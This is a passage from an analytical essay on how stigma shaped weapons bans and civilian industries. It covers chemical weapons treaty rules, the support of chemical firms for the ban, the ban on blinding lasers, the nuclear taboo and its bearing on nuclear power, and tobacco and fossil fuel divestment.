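| Sulfur mustard | Almost none | 1 | Only for research, medicine or protection, and at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals per country |
| Thiodiglycol | Ink solvent | 2 | Declaration above 1 tonne a year, inspection above 10 |
| Phosgene | Making plastics | 3 | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 |
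| Chlorine | Treating water, making plastics | None | No routine declaration, but no use as a weapon |

Companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW each year. Inspectors visit some of the sites to check that they match the declaration. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, though none did in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

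Few other disarmament treaties reassure manufacturers as much as the convention does. Because foreign inspectors in a chemical plant could learn trade secrets, Article VI requires them to avoid "undue intrusion" into legitimate business and to follow an annex on confidential information. It also gives members the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and bars governments from applying the rules in ways that hamper economic development. The preamble calls for free trade in chemicals.

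### One chemical, two legal statuses

Thiodiglycol shows how these rules work together. According to *List of Schedule 2 substances (CWC)*, it is a solvent in inks and an ingredient for mustard agents. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) places it in part B of Schedule 2 and sulfur mustard in Schedule 1.

Suppose an ink company makes 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The chemical is not a weapon if the company's sales account for all 15 tonnes, because ink is an industrial purpose and the quantity fits it. The company still has to report it. UK government (2025) guidance requires a declaration above 1 tonne and allows the OPCW to inspect above 10 tonnes. In India, a plant of this size should expect its first inspection within a year of its first declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The company may export thiodiglycol to other members of the treaty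 but not to countries outside it.

If the company makes the same 15 tonnes but sells only enough ink to use up 2 and stores the other 13 without explanation, the quantity no longer fits the purpose. Unless the company can show another permitted use, the surplus counts as a chemical weapon under the treaty, even though the chemical is the same.

Suppose an army buys half a tonne of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas. The thiodiglycol is already a chemical weapon because of that purpose, even before any mustard gas is made. The amount is below the reporting threshold, but this doesn't change its status, because the threshold only determines who has to file a report.

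Chlorine is the extreme case. It appears on no schedule, and a waterworks can store it without telling the OPCW, but a soldier who packs it into a bomb has made a chemical weapon.

Inspectors cannot observe intent directly, so they rely on indirect evidence such as production records, storage tanks and plant fittings. This evidence is more useful for a scheduled chemical in a registered factory than for a few cylinders of chlorine. The general purpose criterion gives everyone a clear standard for what is wrong, which matters a great deal for stigma, but it does not make violations easy to detect.

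### Why American chemical companies changed sides

American chemical companies opposed limits on gas weapons for decades. When the Geneva Protocol came before the US Senate in 1926, lobbying by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry kept it from a vote, according to NTI, a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction. More than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society had also opposed the ban, adopting resolutions at a meeting in Los Angeles in August 1925 that called it a menace to humanity. The industry was still lobbying against the protocol and for more spending on chemical warfare in the 1960s, and the United States did not join until 1975.

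By 1990 the chemical industry had reversed itself. The U.S. Army wanted to make binary weapons, in which two less toxic ingredients mix to form nerve gas on the way to the target. Companies refused to sell it thionyl chloride, a raw material for one of those ingredients. The government tried to compel one company, Occidental Chemical, to supply it, but gave up. Meanwhile the industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was helping diplomats negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

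One scholar argued in 2011 that the chemical industry was mainly trying to repair its reputation. In 1966 and 1967, students held hundreds of demonstrations against recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm. Veterans sued seven companies over Agent Orange, a dioxin-contaminated weedkiller that American forces had sprayed over Vietnam, and Monsanto's share of the settlement was about $83 million. Residents of Love Canal, in New York State, found chemicals oozing up through their lawns from an old industrial dump. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. On this account, an industry with such a bad reputation will accept costly regulation if it improves the industry's standing and protects its long-term profits.

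Concern for reputation explains the refusals to sell to the Army better than any rival explanation does, since no treaty yet obliged the companies to refuse and they were turning down a paying customer. But Agent Orange was an American scandal, and support for a global ban extended beyond American companies, including to firms that had never made a defoliant. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, singles out a 1989 conference of governments and companies in Canberra, which "underlined the full support of the world's chemical industry" for such a ban. Reputation may still be part of the explanation, because Bhopal had damaged the industry's name everywhere. But the companies could also see that a treaty was coming, and they had good reason to want a say in the inspection rules.

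In 1991 two research organizations, SIPRI and Pugwash, published a study of how inspectors might verify thiodiglycol, and Trapp credits it with clearing up many of the technical problems. Industry representatives helped draft the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting and inspection procedures and its protections for business secrets, and tested them independently. "We helped write the provisions," the trade group said, as quoted in FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet for the ratification debate. The burden on companies was light. The fact sheet estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies, that about 1,800 of them would only have to check a box, and that about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. The White House was trying to win votes and had reason to make the burden look small, but the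 companies also described it as small.

Exports gave the industry another motive. To put pressure on rogue states, the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and these restrictions would apply to American companies if the Senate refused to ratify. The trade group estimated that $600 million in annual sales was at risk. Its president told senators in a letter, quoted in White House's *Business backs the CWC*, that the industry exported $60 billion in goods. The threatened loss was therefore about 1 percent of exports, enough to justify some lobbying but hardly enough to change the industry's politics. Companies had also supported the treaty for more than a decade by the time of the ratification debate, and the trade penalty became a threat only once other countries were ready to bring the treaty into force. Exports explain how hard the industry pushed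 for ratification in 1997 much better than they explain why it had changed sides.

The evidence suggests that stigma can lead an industry to help ban one use of its products to protect the rest. A company gains if the law clearly bans only the use that people hate most, because the other uses then look respectable. Motorola made a similar trade voluntarily, on a smaller scale, when it promised to keep its chips out of landmines.

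The treaty was unusually attractive to chemical companies because weapons were a tiny part of their business and it would also bind their foreign competitors. Their trade group made the second point when it argued that the convention would raise other nations to the American standard. Having little to lose would probably not have been enough to win the companies' support. General Electric would have lost almost nothing by renouncing its mine business, but it refused, and it was not under pressure from a scandal like Bhopal.

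Such a bargain also requires concessions from campaigners. Trapp judges that the chemical industry's support was critical to ratification in many countries, but in return the industry got light inspections and a better reputation. In December 2020 the International Council of Chemical Associations was still assuring the treaty's members of its "unwavering" support in a letter from its secretary general (Jahn, 2020, *ICCA Support for the CWC on the Occasion of its 25th Session*). The council would not have sent such a letter if the treaty had been hurting the industry's business.

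### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them. Engineers could already build lasers, some small enough to carry, that burned a soldier's retina from far away. The United States had several projects under way, and a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Sweden had pressed for a ban for years, arguing that deliberately blinding people for life was cruel beyond any military need. Human Rights Watch publicized the American projects.

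By then, surgeons already operated with lasers, shops scanned prices with them, and armies depended on them to measure distances and guide bombs. The negotiators therefore wrote a narrow rule. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. It also forbids supplying them to anyone else. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, with a threshold on the standard eye chart. It expressly excludes blinding as a side effect of legitimate military lasers, including those that attack an enemy's cameras and sights.

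The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers left every laser then in use legal, so no laser company had to fight it and no army had to give up a weapon it had trained with. But the rule is so narrow that it does not forbid research or production. It also allows "dazzlers" because they are designed to blind people for only a few moments, although a powerful one can do permanent damage at close range. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent gap for temporary harm, since its definition of a toxic chemical includes those that cause temporary incapacitation.

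The ban on blinding lasers has held for three decades, with no confirmed use of such a weapon in battle. Banning a weapon early, before it has owners to defend it, does not guarantee that the ban will last. The Hague declaration of 1899 against gas was just as early, and it lasted less than sixteen years. The difference is probably that gas offered desperate generals a way through the trenches, whereas a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot instead. The laser protocol is good evidence that a narrow ban can spare a large industry, but weaker evidence that stigma can hold back a weapon armies badly want.

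### Breaking the ban and denying it

The taboo against chemical weapons has faced harder tests. On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed around 1,400 people near Damascus. Conventional weapons had already killed about 100,000 Syrians without leading any country to intervene. After the gas attack, the United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical arsenal.

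Price argued at the time that the attack had strengthened the norm. Price thought a single violation does not show that a norm is dead, and that how the violator justifies it and how others react are better evidence. Over a century, governments had gone from defending their use of gas to disowning it. Germany defended gas in 1915 as more humane than bayonets and shells. Iraq refused to admit using it in the 1980s, despite abundant evidence, and in Syria both the government and the rebels denied using it.

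Later events made this look too hopeful. Syria handed over its declared stockpile, but attacks continued, often with chlorine, which inspectors could not have removed because the country needed it to treat water. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government also denied this finding.

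In Ukraine the dispute has been mostly about milder chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that farmers now apply to soil to kill pests, and of using riot control agents to drive soldiers out of their positions. That November the OPCW reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected from a trench, but it did not say who had used it. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accused Ukraine of doing so. As with thiodiglycol, whether CS is legal depends on its purpose. Police in many countries may fire it at a crowd, but the convention forbids any member to use it "as a method of warfare."

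These denials are evidence that the stigma survives. No government now claims a right to gas its enemies, and a government that lies about doing so concedes that the truth would be shameful. But a government loses little by lying, and dual-use chemicals make lying easier. A state caught with sarin has almost no innocent explanation, but chlorine and tear gas have legal uses in every country. Most governments seem to treat lethal gas as taboo in the strict sense, but Syria's government plainly did not and was ashamed only of being caught.

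The governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty did so openly because they thought a country that felt threatened could own landmines without losing respect. Nobody has argued the same for sarin, even in wars that governments believed they might lose.

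## Did the stigma on nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power?

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from splitting atoms, and a plant that enriches uranium for one can enrich it for the other. If stigma spreads from weapons to related civilian products, it should have spread from nuclear weapons to nuclear power. Many people who feared the bomb did come to fear nuclear power stations too, whereas chlorine's use as a weapon did not turn people against the waterworks that use it. It is harder to establish whether fear of the bomb caused the fear of nuclear power.

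### How the taboo on using the bomb arose

In August 1945 about 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. Tannenwald finds that the bomb carried no particular stigma at that point. In her account, people might have come to see it like the bombing of cities, which had become routine, or like poison gas, which the major powers had kept off the battlefield. Some of the scientists who built the bomb predicted in June 1945 that the public might reject it as it had rejected gas. American officials also worried about the comparison with gas, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

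Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo largely to people without nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons, and the UN gave non-nuclear states a place to keep raising the subject. In 1948 a UN commission grouped nuclear weapons with lethal chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction.

The Soviet Union helped stigmatize nuclear weapons for selfish reasons. While building its own, it regularly proposed a ban on their use, because a ban would have hurt the Americans more. A communist-led peace council started the Stockholm petition of 1950, which drew 500 million signatures. American officials dismissed such moves as propaganda but still felt they had to attend disarmament talks, which kept the legitimacy of nuclear weapons in question.

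Grassroots protest grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products. Church groups, students, scientists and housewives demanded an end to testing, and some protesters sailed into the test zones. Tannenwald argues that the protesters changed how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to a poison.

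The Eisenhower administration tried to overcome the stigma on nuclear weapons. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo," Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council in October 1953. That month the administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions," and Dulles spent the next few years arguing in public, without success, that small ones were ordinary weapons. By 1957 he was warning colleagues that using them in a local war would make the United States look like Nazi Germany. In 1958 Eisenhower told his advisers that the new bombs were not "as powerful as is world opinion today."

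Neither man thought that using a small nuclear weapon was wrong. They held back partly because of what others would think of their country, which is how stigma restrains people who do not share it. Later presidents wrote some of this restraint into agreements. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and in 1978 the nuclear powers assured non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would not attack them with nuclear weapons.

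The taboo covers only first use, so the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea can keep their arsenals and spend heavily on new weapons without breaking it.

### Fear of retaliation as a rival explanation

Fear of retaliation alone could explain why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war for eighty-one years. A government that uses one against another nuclear power can expect a nuclear strike in return.

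Tannenwald's best reply to the deterrence explanation is that the superpowers reached a stalemate only in the 1960s, when American officials had already been complaining about the taboo for a decade. The United States also didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its enemies had no bomb. But North Korea had a nuclear-armed ally from the start, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and Tannenwald accepts that scarce bombs and chance may have helped start the habit of not using them. Deterrence and the taboo are also difficult to separate because fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons people protested. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between nuclear powers, but it does much less to explain why Dulles thought he needed a public relations campaign.

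### What people choose when the bomb would save soldiers

Political scientists have tried to measure the nuclear taboo by asking ordinary people what they would do in hypothetical crises. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear strike rose steeply when it was more likely than a conventional strike to destroy an important target. Those who objected seemed mainly worried that other countries would follow the American example and attack the United States or its allies.

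Two of the three researchers, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, then built a harsher test, modeled on Hiroshima. According to Truthout, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 620 Americans for it in July 2015. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the scenario. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor, and the two countries go to war. An invasion stalls after 10,000 American deaths. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 more Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

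Among respondents told that the bombing would be a conventional attack killing 100,000 civilians, 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. The share was 55.6 percent when a nuclear weapon would kill the same number, and 47.7 percent when it would kill 2 million. The first two versions are the most useful for judging stigma because they differ only in the kind of weapon. Making the attack nuclear reduced support by about 11 points, so the stigma was real, but a majority still preferred that attack to the invasion.

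Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that even more people, about 60 percent, would have approved of the strike that killed 2 million if the president had already decided on it. Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) describes a version with a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader keep a purely spiritual role. The deal would have saved both the soldiers and the city, yet 40.3 percent still preferred the nuclear strike, while 41.1 percent preferred the deal. Preble interprets the support for the strike as a desire for vengeance.

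Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults in the fall of 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the article did not mention American deaths, 13.8 percent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 American lives were at stake. Average support across all versions was 31.6 percent, well below the 2015 figure, though the newer sample consisted of paid online volunteers with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. People who held at least five of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held none or one.

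These results do not fit well with people's answers to general poll questions. According to Tannenwald, most Americans have opposed using nuclear weapons first since the mid-1950s. Approval of the Hiroshima bombing had fallen to 46 percent by 2015, and when Pew Research Center asked in 2025 whether it was justified, 35 percent of Americans said yes, 31 percent said no and the rest were unsure. People apparently disapprove of nuclear weapons until they have a strong enough reason to use one, so the American public has no taboo in the strict sense.

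Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the experiments rely on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. The criticism is fair, since respondents don't have to see the consequences of their choices. The experiments also don't show how a president would behave. But expectations about public opinion restrained Eisenhower and Dulles, and the surveys suggest that a president who expected a public outcry could be wrong. Foreign publics may be no more opposed to nuclear use. Surveys in the United States and India described by Lawfare found between 37 and 54 percent support for it even when another country was doing the bombing. However, none of the imagined targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so those figures are weak evidence about opinion in a war between nuclear powers.

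The most awkward result for campaigners comes from a 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino that presented arguments for and against nuclear use side by side. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that legal and moral arguments had little effect. A warning that other countries might copy the United States lowered support for nuclear use, even after people had heard the counterarguments. Self-interest seems to sustain the norm against nuclear use better than shame does, at least when someone is arguing the other side.

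### What the ban treaty added

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave opponents the general legal ban they had lacked. In force since January 2021, it forbids using, possessing or threatening to use the weapons, and helping anyone else do so. At its first review conference, which ended in New York in December 2026, members promised to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence." According to Parke's *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), 101 countries have signed or joined the treaty. Parke heads ICAN, the coalition that campaigned for it. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing, but put off creating a trust fund for this.

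The treaty has not removed any warheads, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. No member of NATO, whose strategy relies on American nuclear weapons, has joined either.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons has had some effect on investors. In January 2018 the Dutch pension fund ABP, one of Europe's largest, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons because views of these weapons had changed, both in Dutch society and internationally. It was also divesting from tobacco. The treaty probably gave ABP a reason it could cite, but this kind of divestment began earlier. Norway's government pension fund had excluded Boeing, Honeywell and several other companies over nuclear weapons work in 2006. The large contractors have kept the work, and divestment does them little harm because their customer is a government that pays in advance and does not care who owns their shares.

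The treaty's preamble repeats that members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so the governments most determined to stigmatize nuclear weapons explicitly exempted nuclear power.

### Atoms for Peace and the bargain over reactors

That exemption goes back to Eisenhower. On December 8, 1953, about six weeks after his administration decided to treat nuclear weapons like other munitions, he told the UN General Assembly that nuclear technology should be used for peaceful purposes. He proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material and use it for farming, medicine and power generation. The Atoms for Peace program that followed offered other countries research reactors, training and fuel.

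Before Atoms for Peace, nuclear technology had been mainly military. Physicists built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, as a step toward the bomb. Atoms for Peace showed the public a beneficial use of nuclear technology, and officials promoted it heavily. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter." The US government also wanted allies and export orders, and American companies kept control of the most important technology, particularly uranium enrichment.

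The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognized their right to nuclear energy and promised them access to equipment and knowledge. The five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons for the time being, if they negotiated in good faith toward disarmament. Like the chemical weapons ban, the treaty allows or prohibits uses according to their purpose, but it exempts these five states from the prohibition on weapons.

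This arrangement protected the industry's reputation, because a country with reactors under inspection could say that it had given up the bomb. But technology supplied for peaceful purposes could still help a country build one. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion." Supplier countries tightened their export rules, and in 1977 President Carter stopped American companies from reprocessing spent fuel, because reprocessing separates plutonium that could go into a bomb. Fear of the bomb had directly caused a commercial loss, but it affected a small part of the industry. Inspectors also concentrate more on enrichment and reprocessing plants than on ordinary power stations.

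Most governments that condemn nuclear weapons do not oppose nuclear power. Tannenwald notes that many non-nuclear states oppose the weapons but remain interested in nuclear power. South Africa and Mexico belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons and run nuclear power stations. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests, also belongs to the treaty, and in October 2024 about 71 percent of its voters supported building a nuclear plant. Austria, the main exception, helped lead the campaign for the treaty and also forbids nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of less than one percentage point, against starting up a finished plant.

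### How fear reached the power station

The public linked reactors to bombs mainly through fallout. A reactor doesn't produce a bomb's blast, but if damaged it can release some of the same radioactive substances that protesters had feared were in milk. Some critics of weapons tests later criticized reactors too. The American physicist Ernest Sternglass blamed infant deaths first on fallout and later on power stations, although most specialists rejected his figures.

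Still, Americans and Europeans mostly welcomed reactors in the 1950s and early 1960s, when fear of nuclear war was at its height. Organized opposition spread in the 1970s, and much of it was about local matters such as land, rivers and safety. Farmers and winegrowers occupied a building site at Wyhl in southwestern Germany in 1975, and the plant was never finished. Two years later, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook plant site in New Hampshire. Seabrook opened in 1990 with one reactor instead of the planned two.

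Reactor accidents then strengthened the critics' case. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident released little radiation and is not known to have killed anyone, but thousands of families fled. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months and spread contamination across much of Europe. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. An accident normally produces event stigma, which fades, but these accidents did more lasting damage because people took them as evidence about every reactor, including those with quite different designs.

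A person can also fear nuclear bombs without fearing reactors. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War*, a 2022 survey, 45.5 percent of participants thought a nuclear war in their lifetime very likely, but 64.5 percent agreed that nuclear power was safe.

*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* is evidence against the idea that fear of nuclear weapons automatically becomes fear of reactors. It covers only one point in time during one war, so it cannot show how either fear develops.

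### Stigma, cost and demand in three countries

The growth of nuclear power slowed, and opposition and cost could each help explain why. Comparing the United States, Germany and France helps to separate their effects.

| Country | Has its own bomb | Nuclear share of electricity, mid-2020s | Main influences on nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | About 19% | Weak demand, high costs and later cheap gas, with delays from public opposition |
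| Germany | No | None since April 2023 | Political opposition, which Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened |
| France | Yes | About two-thirds | A state building program after the 1973 oil shock, then cost overruns |

American utilities ordered reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7 percent a year. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to less than half that rate and borrowing became expensive. Utilities were canceling reactors years before Three Mile Island, and they never finished any that they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They also canceled many coal plants, which suggests that weak demand would have hurt nuclear power even if the public had supported it.

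Cost and public fear overlap as explanations, because fear added to the cost of building plants, though nobody can say exactly how much. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes to half-built plants, and lawsuits added further delays while utilities paid interest on billions of dollars.

The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham reactor in New York in the 1980s at a cost of nearly $6 billion. Local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, the state backed them, and in 1989 the company agreed to close the plant before it had run commercially. The company had already spent the money to build the plant, so construction cost cannot explain the decision.

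Cheap gas hurt nuclear power more than protest did in the 2010s. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island went back into service six years after the accident and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money competing with cheap gas. New reactors also remained difficult to build, even where politicians wanted them. Georgia's two new Vogtle reactors, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

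Germany is the strongest case for stigma. Its anti-nuclear movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and secured a law to phase out reactors. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the deadlines in 2010, then reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and eight reactors closed that year. The last three shut in April 2023, during an energy crisis, though they could still have produced cheap electricity. In 2021 the government had agreed to pay reactor owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. Neither construction costs nor weak demand explains why a country would pay companies to stop running profitable plants. But strong feeling was not enough by itself, because the movement also needed a party that other parties had to bring into coalitions.

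The link to the bomb is clearest in Germany, where many people marched against both reactors and the American missiles that NATO stationed there in the 1980s. But owning the bomb does not seem to have made reactors shameful in France. The country tested its first bomb in 1960, and its governments presented both bombs and reactors as proof of national independence. In 1974 it began a huge reactor-building program to escape its dependence on imported oil.

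French people protested too. One demonstrator died in clashes with police at the site of the Superphénix reactor in 1977, and in 1981 President François Mitterrand dropped a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance. The national program continued because a state-owned utility ran it and local opponents had few ways to block it. The newest French reactor, at Flamanville, joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its budget, which suggests that large reactors can become extremely expensive without much stigma.

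### The revival

Demand for nuclear power returned in the mid-2020s, mostly because technology companies wanted steady electricity for data centers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation, planned to reopen. Meta made a twenty-year deal for the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois in June 2025, and in October 2025 Google agreed to support the reopening of Duane Arnold in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three more companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, some of it from reactors with new designs.

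Governments also became more supportive of nuclear power. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, the World Bank ended its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power, and President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American capacity by 2050. In January 2026 the company that owns the wrecked Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan.

If nuclear power had been under a taboo, companies that care about their image would not have advertised these purchases. Microsoft publicized its deal to buy power from Three Mile Island, the site of the worst nuclear accident in American history, and presented it as good for the climate. Constellation, which owns the plant, did rename it the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former chief executive, and was probably glad to drop the old name.

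Demand from technology companies was not the only reason the stigma faded. In Gallup's polls, American support for nuclear energy fell to 44 percent in 2016 but had recovered to 55 percent by 2023, before most of the companies' nuclear deals, and it reached 61 percent in 2025. Concern about climate change had given people a moral reason to support reactors, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas look dangerous.

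The revival also counts against the idea that the stigma on reactors comes from nuclear weapons. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of rising nuclear risks at the opening of the ban treaty's review conference. Support for reactors rose in those years, when it should have fallen if dread of the weapons still carried over to power stations.

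Some of the damage to nuclear power has lasted even after public disapproval faded. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called Germany's exit a serious strategic mistake, but the country's operators are dismantling their reactors and have shown little interest in returning to nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, about three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum favored reopening it, but too few people turned out for the result to count. Much of the American revival consists of reopening old plants or buying their output, and a company that wants a new reactor still has to find the money and wait years for it to be built.

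### How far a profitable technology can be shamed

Nuclear power shows that a commercially valuable technology can acquire a serious stigma. Germany closed working plants and Austria abandoned a finished one because of it, and an American utility lost a reactor that had cost billions. That is far more than any company lost by giving up landmines or cluster bombs.

Nuclear weapons probably contributed only modestly to the stigma on nuclear power. The bomb made people fear radiation, and some of the first protesters against nuclear power had earlier protested against the bomb, but the stigma became costly for the industry only after reactors had accidents. The diplomats who condemned the weapons kept reassuring people about nuclear power. A campaign against a civilian product should expect only limited help from comparing it to a related weapon.

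It also helped opponents that coal and gas could replace nuclear power. Electricity from those fuels works just as well, so customers lost nothing they could notice when a reactor closed. France had little coal or gas of its own and found the stigma much easier to ignore. Technology companies also ignored it when they decided they needed large amounts of steady, low-carbon power that they could not easily get elsewhere.

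## What has stigma done to profitable civilian industries?

Besides nuclear power, campaigners have tried to stigmatize cigarettes, fossil fuels, genetically modified crops and face recognition, with very different results.

### Tobacco: fewer smokers, larger profits

Anti-tobacco campaigners have stigmatized cigarettes, their makers and, less deliberately, smokers. More than 40 percent of American adults smoked in 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. By the early 2020s, about 11 percent did. The worldwide decline has been slower. BMJ Group's *Tobacco industry “fighting back” with new nicotine products, WHO warns* gives World Health Organization figures of 1.38 billion tobacco users in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2024, although the world's population grew by about a third in that time. Tobacco use has fallen proportionally faster among women than men. According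 to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report*, it fell from 11 to 6.6 percent of women and from 41.4 to 32.5 percent of men between 2010 and 2024.

Stigma was only one cause of the decline in smoking. Governments also raised taxes, banned advertising and paid for help with quitting, and taxes reduce smoking even among people who feel no shame about it. In rich countries a 10 percent rise in price typically cuts consumption by about 4 percent. Stigma probably mattered most for smoking in public. In the 1980s researchers showed that tobacco smoke also harms nonsmokers who breathe it in, so campaigners could argue that people who smoked at work were injuring their colleagues. Many people came to see smoking indoors as rude before legislators banned it, and the bans then added to the stigma, so nobody can separate the effects of stigma and law with much precision.

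Smokers also resist less than the users of most products would. They suffer most of the harm themselves, and most American smokers say in surveys that they want to quit. Campaigners can therefore plausibly claim to be on smokers' side while attacking cigarettes.

Tobacco companies did much better than their reputation. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) puts the market value of the big tobacco companies at $500 billion in 2013, after they had grown nearly 15 percent a year since 1995. During that period American states sued the companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 most of the states won a settlement worth more than $200 billion over twenty-five years. The companies covered the cost largely by raising prices, which addicted customers paid. They also expanded in developing countries and moved into new products.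 More than 100 million people now vape, and cigarette makers sell some of the vapes, so they lose much less when smokers switch to those products.

Most investors kept their tobacco shares. Ansar and colleagues count only about 80 organizations that sold substantial tobacco holdings over three decades, out of roughly 1,000 that might have. Together they sold about $5 billion worth, or 1 percent of the industry's value in 2013. Harvard, one of the best-known sellers, sold nearly $58 million in 1990.

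### The campaign against fossil fuel investments

Climate activists adopted divestment anyway. In July 2012 Bill McKibben, the founder of the climate group 350.org, called in *Rolling Stone* for a campaign driven by "moral outrage" against fossil fuel companies. The group asked institutions to immediately stop buying the companies' shares and bonds and to sell what they held within five years. It tried to shame producers rather than users because nearly everybody uses coal, oil and gas, which supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

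Even if the campaign had fully succeeded, it would have moved a limited amount of money. University endowments and public pension funds, the likeliest institutions to divest, owned about $12 trillion in assets in 2013. Ansar and colleagues estimate that they held 2 to 5 percent of that, or $240 billion to $600 billion, in fossil fuel shares, and about half that amount in the companies' debt. The campaign also could not reach companies such as Saudi Aramco, which the Saudi state owned outright at the time.

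By the mid-2020s, campaigners counted more than 1,600 institutions that had promised to divest at least partly from fossil fuels, with total assets of around $40 trillion. That total includes everything the institutions own, so it greatly overstates how much they sold.

### How selling shares should raise a company's costs

When a pension fund sells oil shares to another investor, it takes no money from the oil company, which was paid when it first issued the shares. The buyer is likely to care less about the climate than the fund did, so shareholder pressure on the company may weaken.

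Divestment can still hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return investors demand before they put money in. A pension fund that sells its shares has to accept a slightly lower price to find a buyer. The buyer pays less for the same expected profits, and so expects a higher return. New investors will want that higher return too, so the company drops projects that would only just have paid for themselves. If this happens to enough companies, the industry shrinks.

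Suppose an oil company can develop a field for $100 million and expects it to earn $8.5 million a year indefinitely. If investors demand an 8 percent annual return, the field is worth 8.5 ÷ 0.08, or $106.25 million, and the company develops it. If they demand more than 8.5 percent, the field is worth less than it costs to develop, and the company leaves the oil in the ground.

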